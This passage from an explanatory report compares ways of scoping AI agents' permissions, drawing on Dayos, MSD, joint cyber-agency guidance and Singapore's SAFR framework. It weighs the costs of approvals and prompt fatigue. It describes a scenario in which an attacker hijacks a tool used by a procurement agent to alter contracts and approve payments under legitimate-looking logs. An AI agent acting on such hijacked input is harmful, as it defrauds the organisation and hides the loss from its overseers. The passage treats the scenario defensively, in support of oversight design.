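Two of the framework's case studies make that decision differently. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and puts the higher levels through tougher review, so its unit is the agent. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

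| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30% | Account updates, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and act once an engineer approves |
| 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos's method is closer to the procedure here, because one agent can have more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. The boundaries between tiers need care, though. Granting someone access usually means changing a permission, but access requests are in the first tier and permission changes are in the third. Dayos reports that the new system saves it $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a firm can work this way but not that the tiers prevent losses.

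The joint guidance from the cyber agencies is stricter. It includes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviewed its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent took every action. The ceiling and the phone call in the model grant would limit that kind of damage, and regular expiry would force someone to review the permissions again.

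The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. A firm that followed this advice closely would probably keep payments and bank changes with its staff. The model grant carries more risk than that, and depends on the payment software and the clerk to contain it.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a white paper on SAFR, a framework for banks. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the software first verifies the agent's identity, then compares each proposed action with the institution's rules. It denies, escalates, executes or observes the action and records the decision in an append-only log. This would be a good way to enforce rules for action classes, but the institution still has to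 write them. The framework is voluntary, since it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

### Whether fine-grained grants are worth the cost

Detailed grants take time to write, enforce and update, and for some work that effort outweighs the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor" that exempts short, predictable and unimportant tasks from their full delegation process, because negotiating and verifying the work could take more effort than the task is worth.

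At $50 an hour, the clerk's two hours of daily phone calls cost the firm $100 a day, or $25,000 over 250 working days. If the calls prevent a fault that would otherwise have run for 20 working days, they save $160,000, so they pay for themselves if such a fault occurs at least once every six years or so. If suppliers would have complained within five working days, the calls save only $40,000, and the fault has to occur about every 19 months for the firm to break even.

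Adding the same detail everywhere would be much harder to justify. Suppose software like Noyan's, which can set permissions for each task as it is assigned, withheld a needed permission in 23 percent of the firm's 400 daily tasks. Staff would then have 92 stuck tasks to fix. At five minutes each, that would take nearly eight hours a day, about four times as long as the phone calls. The firm would do better to start with a simple task grant with a request number, a budget and an end date, and to add automatic permissions only if a trial on its own tasks shows that few get stuck.

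Besides taking time, frequent approval requests can cause prompt fatigue, which Wei and Xiong treat as a security weakness. They suggest counting approvals per completed task. Under the model grant, people review 40 larger orders and 20 bank changes a day, or 0.15 approvals per task. If they had to approve every act except searches, they would handle 2.5 approvals per task and would probably read each request less carefully.

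A firm whose assistant places only a few orders a month can stop after the third step. A prepaid card with a $300 monthly limit and a named employee who reads the statement would keep the firm's direct losses below the cost of writing the other rules.
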